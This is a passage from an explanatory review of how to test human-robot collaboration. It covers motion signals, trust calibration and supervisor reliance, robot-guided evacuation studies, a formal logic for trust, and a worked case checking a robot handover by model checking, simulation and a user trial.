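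Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, even though most were wrong. Body movements tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to 4.2. A team that measured only confidence would therefore have preferred the robot with no signal.

Some videos combined conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. People were no less confident with these signals than with no signal, and their trust fell only slightly. People may not be alarmed by a robot that announces the wrong direction, so the team needs to require that every signal match the movement that follows. It can check this in simulation, without any participants.

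Speech and text may work less well in real settings than on video, because of noise, because people speak different languages and because some can't see the display. The study's pictures also showed the display enlarged. *Mirror Skin* (2025) describes research on cues from a robot's eyes, head and arms, and on signals that appear before the robot moves. It notes that light and obstructions limit projections. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) cites a study in which a robotic forklift projected its path onto the floor, which improved people's response times and sense of safety. But it notes that such work assumes people give the robot their full attention.

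Augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view, can show the arm's path or the area it is about to enter. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports on a 2020 study of diesel engine assembly that used projectors and headsets to show safety zones. Compared with a workstation where people and robots did not collaborate, the robot's idle time fell by more than half and the job took 20–24% less time. Because the baseline had no collaboration, these improvements can't all be attributed to the displays.

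A headset might also create a hazard. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared five set-ups with ten people, from ordinary reality to full virtual reality. Collisions occurred only with the plain augmented-reality display, at an average of one for every two people. The overall difference among the set-ups was statistically significant, but no difference between any two of them was. Ten people are too few to prove that the display caused the collisions, but the result is a reason to count collisions in a larger trial.

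### Motion planned around people

A robot can plan its path around people instead of showing them where it will go. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared such a robot with one that took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people finished a shared task 5.57% faster and felt safer and more comfortable. The person and robot also moved at the same time 19.9% more, and the average distance between them was 15.1% greater.

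This is good evidence that avoiding people need not slow the work down, but it doesn't show that people predicted the robot better, because the robot's own detours may account for the extra distance. A robot that changes its path whenever someone moves may even be harder to predict. *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues, 2021) describes how such changes can make workers anxious and proposes a device that communicates the planned path through touch. A team can test whether people are predicting the robot by recording both the distance and whether they can name the arm's next position. If the distance grows but the answers get worse, workers are relying on the robot to detect them.

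### Faults that people can learn to expect

People may learn to predict both a robot's normal movements and its failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* compared repeated failures with varied ones in a puzzle task. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth of six puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up and carried on as if it had. Of the 54 participants, 18 saw the same failure three times and 36 saw all three kinds.

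The robot's awareness of its failures also varied. It either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong and asked for help if needed, or explained the failure and apologised. When it explained the failure, it also corrected a misplaced piece or a failed grasp.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. After that, trust didn't differ significantly between repeated and varied failures. People rated the robot as less intelligent if the second failure was of a new kind, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem, even if it couldn't identify exactly what was wrong. When it froze, acknowledging the problem made no reliable difference.

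The silent failures also left people unsure what to do. One participant thought a misplaced piece meant they had misunderstood the puzzle. On a factory line, a worker with the same doubt might adjust a correct part to fit the robot's mistake, which is a good reason to have the robot report failures it can detect.

The study measured ratings, not whether participants foresaw the next failure or how soon they noticed it, and the researchers had told them not to touch anything while the robot was acting. It therefore doesn't show that people handle a familiar fault more safely. The participants were also mostly students and university staff, with an average age of 26. A safety team could ask people before each run what they expect to go wrong, then time how long they take to notice a failure. It should also watch for workarounds, since a worker who knows that the gripper often drops parts may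 start holding her hand underneath.

### When people stop watching

A predictable robot can make people less attentive, as with the worker who stopped watching the gripper after several hundred good handovers. Testing whether people still watch the robot is part of testing reliance. Making the robot less predictable is a poor way to keep people attentive. Odd movements make the arm harder to dodge, and they don't reliably make people careful, since some participants worked calmly beside the erratic arm.

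It is better to keep the normal movement regular and give a warning before any unusual one. To test the warning, the team can let people complete a long series of normal cycles, then give the warning and have the arm take a different but harmless path. If people notice the warning only after the arm has moved, it comes too late or is too easy to miss.

### Controllers that move differently each time

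A robot with a learned controller may not have one normal way of moving. A *diffusion policy*, for example, turns random noise step by step into a series of actions, so it can produce different paths in the same scene. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) builds on this type of controller so that the robot moves in a predictable or a legible style. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also works on how clearly such a controller shows the robot's goal. Choosing a style should help, but the team still has to check how much the paths vary.

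Participants should see more than one typical path. The team could run the controller several hundred times on the same scene in simulation, score every path with the legibility formula and show participants the least legible ones. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues did something similar with the erratic planner in the tea study by choosing the least legible of a small set of paths. The scores can help select paths for the trial but can't replace it, because the formula's measure of efficiency may not match what participants consider efficient. The scene should also include the usual clutter. *Through the Clutter* (2024) tested legible motion on real robots with and without clutter, and Bo and colleagues cite the study as showing that clutter makes motion harder to read.

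If the arm's paths vary too much for people to predict, the team can restrict the arm to part of the workspace, such as the back half of the bench. The small conventional program between the learned controller and the motors can block any movement outside that area. Workers then know that the front half is clear without having to predict the arm's exact path, and a painted line can show them the boundary.

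## Testing whether people rely on the robot when they should

A worker who can predict a robot arm's movements may stop watching it and get on with her own job. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the arm fails and what happens when it does. Her trust doesn't prove she is right to stop watching, because people may also trust a robot that fails in ways they don't notice, or one that has avoided failure so far only by luck.

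Lee and See therefore judge trust by how well it matches what the machine can do. They define *misuse* as relying on a machine that isn't up to the job, and *disuse* as rejecting one that is. (Hazard analysts use "misuse" more broadly, for any use the designer didn't intend.) *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Suppose a gripper drops one dry box in 1,000 but one wet bottle in five. A worker who trusts it equally with both is badly calibrated, even if she is right about its average. *Resolution* is Lee and See's term for how finely trust tracks such differences.

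Each time the robot acts, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The person relies on the robot | The person intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot is right** | The work continues | The person interrupts good work |
| **The robot is wrong** | The failure gets through | The person catches the failure |

Frequent outcomes in the top right suggest disuse, and frequent outcomes in the bottom left suggest misuse. A single case proves little, since even a very good robot will sometimes fail someone who was right to rely on it. A tester has to count both kinds of error, because a supervisor who stopped the arm every time would catch all its failures but also intervene needlessly. Needless interventions can be dangerous too, for example if a worker reaches into the cell to adjust a part that was already in the right place.

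### A better robot with a less attentive supervisor

Suppose a robot fails once in 100 tasks, and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures. One task in 1,000 then ends in an uncaught failure. The manufacturer improves the robot so that it fails only once in 200 tasks. The supervisor now has less reason to watch and misses 40% of the failures, so uncaught failures double to one task in 500.

| In 10,000 tasks | Original robot | Improved robot |
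|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 50 |
| Share the supervisor misses | 10% | 40% |
| Failures that get through | 10 | 20 |

The robot fails half as often, but the supervisor misses twice as many failures, 2 in every 1,000 tasks instead of 1. The improvement makes the team safer only if the supervisor misses fewer than 20% of the robot's failures.

The supervisor's trust may be perfectly calibrated throughout. She correctly believes that the improved robot succeeds in 99.5% of its tasks, and if she has other work to do, it is reasonable for her to watch less. Requiring operators to have calibrated trust would therefore not prevent this problem. Limiting the failures that get through would be better, and testing against that limit means measuring both the robot's failure rate and the share of those failures that people miss.

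To measure that share, the team can stage one harmless failure for each participant after a long series of normal tasks. If 24 of 60 people miss it, the true share is probably between 28% and 53%, which is above the 20% limit. If 6 of 15 miss it, the range also includes shares below 20%, so the team can't tell whether the improvement helped.

### Questionnaires, bets and behaviour

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. In a widely used one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system." Using it is cheap and makes studies easier to compare, but a score of 6 doesn't correspond to any number of failures per 1,000 tasks, so it can't show whether the trust is justified. A tester can get closer by asking people to predict how many of the next 100 parts the robot's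 gripper will drop, then comparing their answers with the robot's log.

Asking people more questions about trust may not reveal much more. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people looked at an AI system's predictions about pictures of skin lesions and rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people barely distinguished between them.

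Bets give people a reason to judge a robot's reliability carefully. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, participants staked $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss. Someone who chooses the robot presumably thinks it has at least an even chance of success. But a robot that succeeds only slightly more than half the time would be too unreliable for a factory. A safety team could replace the coin with a lottery that wins 99 times in 100, although many people find it hard to tell a 99% chance from one slightly higher or lower.

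The time people take to intervene is a direct measure of reliance. If a part falls two seconds after the grip starts to slip, the team needs to know how many people press stop within two seconds. Even if the average is 1.5 seconds, a large group could be reacting too late. Someone may also react slowly because they had trouble finding the button, so it helps to time each person once with a failure that the tester has announced.

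An eye tracker can show whether someone was watching before the failure. Suppose a worker looks at the gripper for one second in every ten, and a slip is visible for three seconds. The chance that she looks while the slip is visible is (3 + 1) / 10, or 40%. If she looks for one second in every five, the chance is 80%. She will notice fewer slips than this, because people can look at a gripper while thinking about something else.

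Measuring heart rate and sweating can show how aroused someone is without interrupting the work. But lifting a heavy box or working in a hot building also raises both, and a calm person may be well informed or unaware of a danger. These signals are more useful for choosing which moments to ask the person about than for measuring trust.

### Following a robot that has just failed

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a staged fire that Paul Robinette and colleagues ran with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a conference room. For some people, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building,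 away from the marked exit they had come in through.

In the main experiment, half the participants had seen the robot perform badly minutes earlier. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 26 people followed it, two never left the room, and the researchers removed two from the study. The team also ran smaller tests with other failures. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and three left through the marked exit.

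The result may overstate how readily people follow a bad robot in a real fire. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that participants might have felt safe, been polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The hallway they had come through was also smoky, so they had some reason to try another exit. The tests in which the robot made obvious errors during the emergency are better evidence of misuse. Some people stopped following it because of these errors, but others still went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

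In a 2015 experiment reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people to a house with a home robot that behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then asked them to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away unopened letters and log in to someone's password-protected laptop. People thought less of the faulty robot, but its faults made little difference to whether they did as it asked. According to Cision's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, compliance was almost 90%.

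A visitor to a research house may assume that the letters are props and that somebody has approved the requests. People might behave differently with their own letters. But a care worker or temporary employee is also in someone else's building, and may also assume that whoever set up the robot knows what it is doing. Researchers running a trial for such a workplace should include a request that people ought to refuse, make refusing easy, and ask participants afterwards what they thought would happen.

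In other experiments, people acted on their distrust. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice and choose each time whether to use a robot guide. A good guide reached the exit within 30 seconds. One bad guide took 90 seconds, and another led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. Self-reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance, and people's answers largely matched their choices, with a correlation of 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match. If half the people had trusted the robot and half had used it, about 87% would have acted in line with their answers.

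Participants in the maze made their choice before each round, with no smoke and no researcher nearby, so they could act on their opinions more easily than people can during an alarm. The study also used only failures that people recognised. In pilot tests, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was, and others didn't understand that a robot repeatedly hitting a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these versions because they took too long or confused people. That was sensible for their purpose, but a safety team should keep such failures in its trial, because people can't adjust their trust after a failure they don't recognise.

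Whether people follow a robot also depends on what others around them do. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used a virtual office where a robot had already led participants in a figure of eight. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. When the robot gave no explanation, 12% of participants followed it and 78% followed the crowd. A trial with one person in an empty room may therefore give a wrong estimate of how often people would follow a robot in a busy hospital corridor.

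### Which failures people forgive

The betting study, published in March 2026, compared five failures in a simple task. A robot arm was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin, and 326 people watched it on video. The researchers combined each person's bet with their confidence in it, on a scale from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table lists how much the score changed after a video that showed only the failure:

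| What the robot did | Average change |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.2 |

People seemed to forgive a smoothly executed mistake more easily than a clumsy one, but the evidence is weak. After correction for testing several hypotheses, the difference among the failures had a p-value of 0.068, just above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

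More worryingly, 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. People could make the same mistake on an assembly line if a robot arm neatly fits the wrong screw. A trial that stages only dropped parts and frozen arms would make supervisors look better at catching failures than they are.

Confidence also returned quickly. After two more videos of the robot succeeding, 95% of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those who had first seen only a failure still scored lower on average than the others (3.9 against 4.6). Betting on a robot that has succeeded in two out of three attempts is sensible when the alternative is a coin toss. One participant also concluded that the robot had resolved its error, which three attempts can't show.

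*Understanding the effects of robots' errors on people's trust in HRI* reports that errors damaged trust more when they came early and had severe consequences. If a robot fails badly in its first week, people could therefore avoid relying on it long after an engineer has repaired it.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* summarises studies that followed people over time. Alzahrani and colleagues found that people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections.

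Growing trust in a machine that isn't improving could be good or bad. The logistics workers were correcting the system's suggestions, a sign that they had learned what it could do. Someone who has just got used to a robot might report the same increase in trust while catching fewer of its errors. A team that follows users for several months should record how many errors they correct as well as how much they trust the robot.

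### High trust among simulated workers

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, seems to offer a dramatic example of misplaced trust. In one scenario, only 33% of tasks succeeded, yet trust was higher than in any other scenario. But the "people" were software agents whose trust rose and fell according to programmed rules. The scenarios also started with different levels of trust, on a scale from 0 to 100:

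| Scenario | Robot reliability | Successful tasks | Trust at the start | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 64% | 20 | 38 |
| Baseline | 70% | 51% | 50 | 59 |
| High workload | 70% | 51% | 50 | 61 |
| Optimal | 82% | 57% | 50 | 63 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 33% | 70 | 73 |

Participants trusted the unreliable robot most at the end largely because they had trusted it most at the start. Trust in it rose by only 3 points, compared with 18 for the most reliable robot. The scenarios also differed in other ways, such as how often the robots communicated, so even these increases don't isolate the effect of reliability.

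Kalluri compared eight of the model's correlations with those from a large review of experiments on people, and only four fell within the expected range. The simulation is useful for exploring the consequences of assumptions about trust. For instance, Kalluri gave each failure more weight than each success, but trust still grew because successes and other sources of trust outweighed the failures. A trial would be needed to find out whether real workers would keep trusting a robot that fails this often.

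### Which remedies change what people do

A remedy for misplaced trust should make people intervene more often when the robot is wrong, without making them intervene much more when it is right. Many studies measure only whether trust goes up or down.

Some behavioural evidence, though from aviation, suggests that showing people a machine's confidence helps. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a decision aid for ice on aircraft with two groups of 15 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. A robot could show low confidence for a wet bottle and high confidence for a dry box. This helps only if the robot fails more often when its confidence is low, which the team can check from the robot's logs before involving any users.

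The evidence on telling people about a system's limits consists mainly of ratings. Ventura and colleagues showed one group that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a skin lesion could change an AI system's prediction. This group rated individual predictions differently from the group given the least information, but the two groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire didn't reliably differ once the researchers allowed for people's earlier attitudes. Experience with 15 cases also didn't bring people's trust closer to the system's real performance. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study can't show whether the warning would have changed their decisions.

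Ventura and colleagues also cite experiments in which over-reliance fell when people had to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. In a factory, an inspector could record whether a part is in place before the screen shows the robot's result. This takes extra time, so it makes the most sense for the few steps where a missed failure could injure someone.

A robot's explanations can change people's behaviour without improving it. In a virtual office experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, 22% of people followed the robot when it simply asked them to. The figure was 25% when it added "because I am a robot", 32% when it called itself an emergency robot, and 44% when it claimed to know the closest exit, although both exits were equally far away. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and delayed their escape by about seven seconds. People had no good way to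 check the robot's claim about the closest exit, so a faulty robot making the same claim would probably have been just as persuasive.

Apologies and promises raise the same concern. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested them with 319 people in a simulated evacuation. Apologies and promises could repair trust when the robot made them as it asked people to trust it again, but not when it made them immediately after its mistake. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites a study by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. Trust fell further than if the robot had made no response. Repairing trust makes sense after an engineer has fixed the fault, but before then an apology may persuade people to rely on a robot they were right to doubt.

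Experiencing failures in training seems to change how people behave. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards. The group was too small to show how many more real errors people would catch after such training, or how long the effect would last.

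An employer can extend this practice into daily work. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A robot could similarly present an empty gripper or a wrong but harmless part from time to time. The supervisor of the improved robot would then see failures more often than once in 200 tasks, and the employer could regularly estimate the share she misses. The system has to reveal each staged failure immediately, so that nobody dismisses a real failure as a test.

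Alerts can greatly reduce the number of missed failures, but only if people respond to them. Suppose the improved robot gives an alert for 90% of its failures, and the supervisor responds to 95% of alerts but has come to rely on them so much that she misses 90% of the failures that occur without one. Of 50 failures in 10,000 tasks, she misses about 2 that trigger an alert and 4 or 5 that don't, for a total of about 7, compared with 20 before.

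Now suppose the alert also goes off in 2% of the tasks that are going well. In 10,000 tasks, this adds 199 false alarms to the 45 real ones, so fewer than one alert in five is real. If the supervisor therefore responds to only 60% of alerts, they miss 18 failures despite an alert, plus the 4 or 5 that cause no alert. This is slightly worse than having no alerts at all. A test of an alert should therefore run long enough for people to experience its false alarms. If the robot can detect a failure reliably, having it stop by itself is safer still.

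### Writing trust into formal logic

Some researchers want to check trust with the same kind of automatic search that finds mode confusion. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) extends a logic for statements such as "with probability *p*, the robot will eventually complete the task" so that it can also represent what people and robots believe, want and intend. The extended logic, called PRTL*, distinguishes three kinds of trust. With *competence* trust, a person believes that the robot is able to do the task. With *disposition* trust, she believes that it is willing to do the task or, for an ordinary machine, that its program will make it do so. With *dependence* trust, she believes that she needs the robot, or is at least better off relying on it.

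The logic treats the degree of trust as an expectation weighted by beliefs. Suppose a worker is 90% sure that a robot holds a part until she has gripped it, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it lets go after a fixed time. A handover succeeds 99% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. Her expectation of success is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961

If she relies on the robot whenever this figure is above 0.95, she will take the part with one hand. But if the robot actually uses the timer, the true figure is 0.70. A team could look for such mismatches with a requirement like this:

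always (she relies on the robot → the handover succeeds with probability of at least 0.95)

The model also needs a rule for how her beliefs change. If she updates them by the laws of probability, one failed handover raises the probability she assigns to the timer from 10% to 77%, because failures are much more common with the timer. Her expectation of success drops to 0.77, so she stops relying on the robot.

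Participants in Salem's experiment thought less of the faulty robot but mostly did as it asked. A model in which people rely on a robot only when their trust is high enough would have wrongly predicted that many of them would refuse. To use the logic in a safety check, a team would need data on what different users believe at the start, how failures and successes change those beliefs, and when people act on them. The logic represents initial beliefs with *preference functions*, the probabilities one party assigns to another's goals and intentions, but the team has to supply those probabilities.

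In the full logic, beliefs can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the number of situations has no limit. Huang and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer every question of this kind, but they also identify restricted versions that a program can decide. For example, a team might model a worker who remembers only her last five handovers, then test whether real workers' behaviour fits that assumption.

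In *Quantitative Verification for Human-CPS*, Feng welcomes PRTL* as a step towards closing the gap between psychologists' detailed models of people and the simpler models that a model checker can handle. Feng also recommends working with experts in the relevant field.

A team that lacks data on beliefs can leave them out of the model. It can measure the share of staged failures that people miss after 10, 100 and 1,000 normal tasks, and enter those shares into an ordinary probabilistic model. This model can't explain why a supervisor stops watching, but the team can use it to calculate how many failures people would miss and how often it would have to stage a failure to keep that number below its limit.

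## A worked case: one handover checked in three ways

A team can apply a model checker, a simulation and a user trial to the same task and use each to correct the others. Webster and colleagues did this with the handover of a table leg, in a study published in its final version in November 2019. They call the approach *corroborative* verification and validation. When two methods disagree, the team looks for a mistake in a model of the task, the translation of a requirement or the software tools, then corrects it and checks again.

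### The task and the requirements

The robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body. A signal from the person starts the handover. When the robot holds out the object, she says that she is ready and pulls gently. The robot then checks three conditions:

- **Gaze:** A motion-tracking system estimates from the position and angle of her head whether she is looking at the object.
- **Pressure:** Changes in the position of the robot's fingers indicate whether she is taking the weight.
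- **Location:** The motion-tracking system checks whether her hand is on the object.

The robot should let go only if all three conditions hold within a time limit. Otherwise it should keep the object and end the handover.

The researchers wrote eight requirements, based partly on the ISO standards for industrial and personal care robots:

1. At least 95% of handovers succeed (1a, for a factory), or at least 60% (1b, for a research laboratory).
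2. If the person is not ready, the robot does not hand over the object.
3. If the person is ready, the robot hands it over.
4. The robot reaches a decision within a set time.
5. The robot always times out, decides to let go or decides not to.
6. The robot does not close its hand when the person is too close.
7. The robot starts at a restricted speed.
8. Within 10 centimetres of the person, the robot's hand moves at less than 250 millimetres per second.

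They compared the three methods mainly on the success rate, because a percentage can reveal differences that a yes or no would hide.

### Five results for one success rate

| Check, in order | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trial with ten people | 88 of 100 |
| Adjusted simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Revised formal model | 88.0% |

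The first formal model assumed a person who did everything right and sensors that were each correct 95% of the time. The 95% was a guess, because the researchers had no data yet. The success rate was still almost 100% because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for 100 seconds. If all three sensors are correct at once 86% of the time (0.95³), six rounds in a row will all fail only about eight times in a million.

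The simulation ran the robot's real control software. While watching early runs, the researchers noticed that the object sometimes fell out of the robot's hand, which they hadn't considered. The formal model couldn't represent this. The simulation's automatic checker would have missed it too, because the checker started only after all three sensors had reported that the person was ready. The researchers changed the checker to start when the robot grasps the object, and then counted 80 successes in 100 runs.

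Before inviting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object only three times, so the simulated grip was much too weak. Ten people then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The researchers used videos and sensor logs to trace the 12 failures to three causes. In seven, the person pulled too gently for the robot to detect the pressure. In three, the tracking system briefly lost the object and recorded it in the wrong place. In the other two, the robot dropped the object.

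The difference between 80 and 88 successes in 100 could easily be chance. The causes of failure differed much more, since the simulated robot failed by dropping objects and the real one mostly because of its sensors. If the simulated robot had dropped 12 objects instead of 20, the totals would have matched, but the simulation would still have shown the wrong causes. A team should therefore compare failures by cause as well as in total.

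The researchers then gave the simulation more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, and made the simulated tracker misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the weakest pull by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1, so that the pressure sensor failed about as often as it had in the trial. The new simulation produced 439 successes in 500 runs.

In one of those runs, the control software crashed because its motion planner didn't respond in time and the software had no code to handle the delay. The computer's workload during the simulation may have caused the crash, but the researchers cautiously assumed that it could also happen on the real robot. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has only an 18% chance of appearing in a trial of 100. Simulating all 500 took less than ten hours of computing.

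Finally, the researchers replaced the guessed sensor errors in the formal model with the measured ones, and the success rate stayed at almost 100%. The pressure sensor had failed in 7 of 98 *handovers*, but the model applied this rate to every *reading* and let the robot try again. Trying again helps with random errors, but may not help if the person keeps pulling too gently. When they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Including dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%, and including the crash lowered it to 88.0%.

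### Reproducing the final figure by hand

The revised model has 15,623 states, but four numbers are enough to calculate its success rate:

(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first two fractions are the shares of handovers in which the pressure and location sensors worked. They are out of 98 because the robot dropped the object in the other two. The 0.98 is the share of handovers without a drop, and the 0.998 is the share of simulated runs without a crash.

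The calculated success rate matches the trial's partly by luck, because two differences cancel out. The formula treats the two sensor errors as independent, so both would occasionally spoil the same handover, which never happened in the trial. Allowing for this overlap raises the calculated rate by 0.2 percentage points. Including the crash, which also never happened in the trial, lowers it by 0.2 points.

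### What the agreement is worth

Webster and colleagues summarise the three final results as 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1. This range describes how close the three figures are to each other, not how precisely anyone knows the robot's true success rate. The simulation and the formal model took most of their failure rates from the trial, so they were bound to end up near 88%, and their agreement with the trial is not independent confirmation. If the trial had produced 75 successes by chance, the same adjustments would have brought the other two figures close to 75%.

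The researchers concede that the trial alone would have given a similar success rate, and that the close match slightly overstates the simulation's accuracy. They defend the approach because disagreements between the methods expose mistakes, and the study supports this well. Comparing the methods revealed a formal model in which nothing could fall and sensor errors that applied to the wrong unit. Building and watching the simulation also exposed a checker that ignored drops and a crash that the trial didn't reveal.

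The researchers also argue that starting with less demanding methods saves effort. The first formal check took less than a minute of computing. The simulation then showed that the grip needed testing, which they could do without volunteers.

The team can also use a corrected model to compare repairs. If they fixed the pressure sensor completely, the formula would give (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998, or 94.8%, just short of the factory requirement. Fixing the crash as well would bring it to 95.0%, with no margin, so they would also need to improve the tracking or the grip. They could not have learned this from the trial's total of 88 successes alone.

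The researchers' advice is weaker when the methods still disagree. If three methods put a system's reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, the researchers suggest concluding that it is at least 92%. But all three estimates may be too high if they share a mistake, such as assuming that the person always cooperates.

### How certain is the 88%?

With 88 successes in 100 independent handovers, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 80% to 94%. The interval excludes a 95% success rate, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the robot meets the laboratory requirement but not the factory one.

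But the handovers may not be independent, because each person did ten. Two people together had seven of the 12 failures, and four had none. Treating each person's success rate as a single measurement gives an interval of roughly 78% to 98%, which includes 95%. The robot still clearly passes the 60% requirement and probably, but not certainly, falls short of 95%. The researchers found no significant effect of robotics experience or of practice during the trial. Those tests don't cover other differences between people, such as how hard they pull, and ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

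Eight of the ten participants were roboticists or robotics students. They succeeded in 72 of 80 handovers, and the other two people in 16 of 20, which is too little data for a comparison. Everyone first practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. Seven people needed more than three attempts, so each failed at least once in practice, and those failures didn't count towards the result. The 88% success rate is therefore for people who had just learned the task, and a hospital visitor taking an object from the robot for the first time would probably do worse.

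The success rate is also a poor measure of safety. In ten of the 12 failures the robot kept hold of the object, which is annoying but usually harmless. In the other two it dropped the object, which matters more if the object is a table leg above someone's foot. Two drops in 100 handovers are compatible with a true drop rate from 0.2% to 7%, again assuming the handovers are independent.

### What none of the methods tested

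The researchers checked the other requirements too, but did not try to make the methods agree on them:

| Requirement | Trial: passed | Simulation: passed | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Not ready, no handover | Never tested | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| 3. Ready, handover | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| 4. Decision in time | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| 5. Always a decision or time-out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
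| 6. Hand stays open if person too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 7. Restricted speed at start | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 8. Slow within 10 cm | 90 of 90 | Never tested | Not modelled |

The second requirement is the most important for safety, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. In the trial, everyone was ready every time. The simulated person also did everything right, but the checker defined "ready" as "all three sensors report that she is ready", so the 53 tests were presumably runs in which the sensors failed to recognise that the person was ready. The same definition explains why the third requirement never failed in the simulation, although the real robot did not let go in ten of the trial's handovers when the person was ready.

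The formal proof adds little because the modelled person always cooperates and the modelled sensors never report that she is ready when she isn't. Nothing in the model could therefore make the robot let go too early. The model checker proved this requirement trivially, as Webster, Western and colleagues noted in *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), an earlier version of the study. So none of the three methods tested what the robot does when someone really isn't ready.

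The simulation and the formal model check different interpretations of the fourth requirement. The formal version starts timing only when all three sensors have reported that the person is ready. The crash happens before that, so it violates the requirement in the simulation but not in the formal model.

In the simulation, the person and robot never came within 10 centimetres of each other, so it provides no evidence about the robot's speed at close range. The trial does provide such evidence, because they came that close in 90 of the recorded handovers. However, the researchers measured speeds and distances with the robot's own sensing systems, so a sensor error could have hidden a violation. They recommend independent sensors for real safety checks.

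The article's results for the starting speed also conflict. The text reports violations in 78 of 98 tests, but the table lists 78 passes and 20 violations. The table is probably right, because it also gives a pass rate of 0.8 and the text describes the violations as occasional. Western and three co-authors of the study have published the recordings and the checkers' reports, so someone could check which figure is correct. Even if the table is right, the robot moved too fast in about one test in five while returning to its starting position. This is a more direct safety problem than the 88% success rate, and the researchers recommend adding a speed limit.

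BERT 2 met the sixth requirement in all 25 tests in the trial, even though it had no proximity sensor. The 2016 version gives a calculated 92.5% chance of meeting this requirement, and the final version leaves it out of the formal model. The trial result may be due more to where people put their hands than to the robot.

### What a fuller check would add

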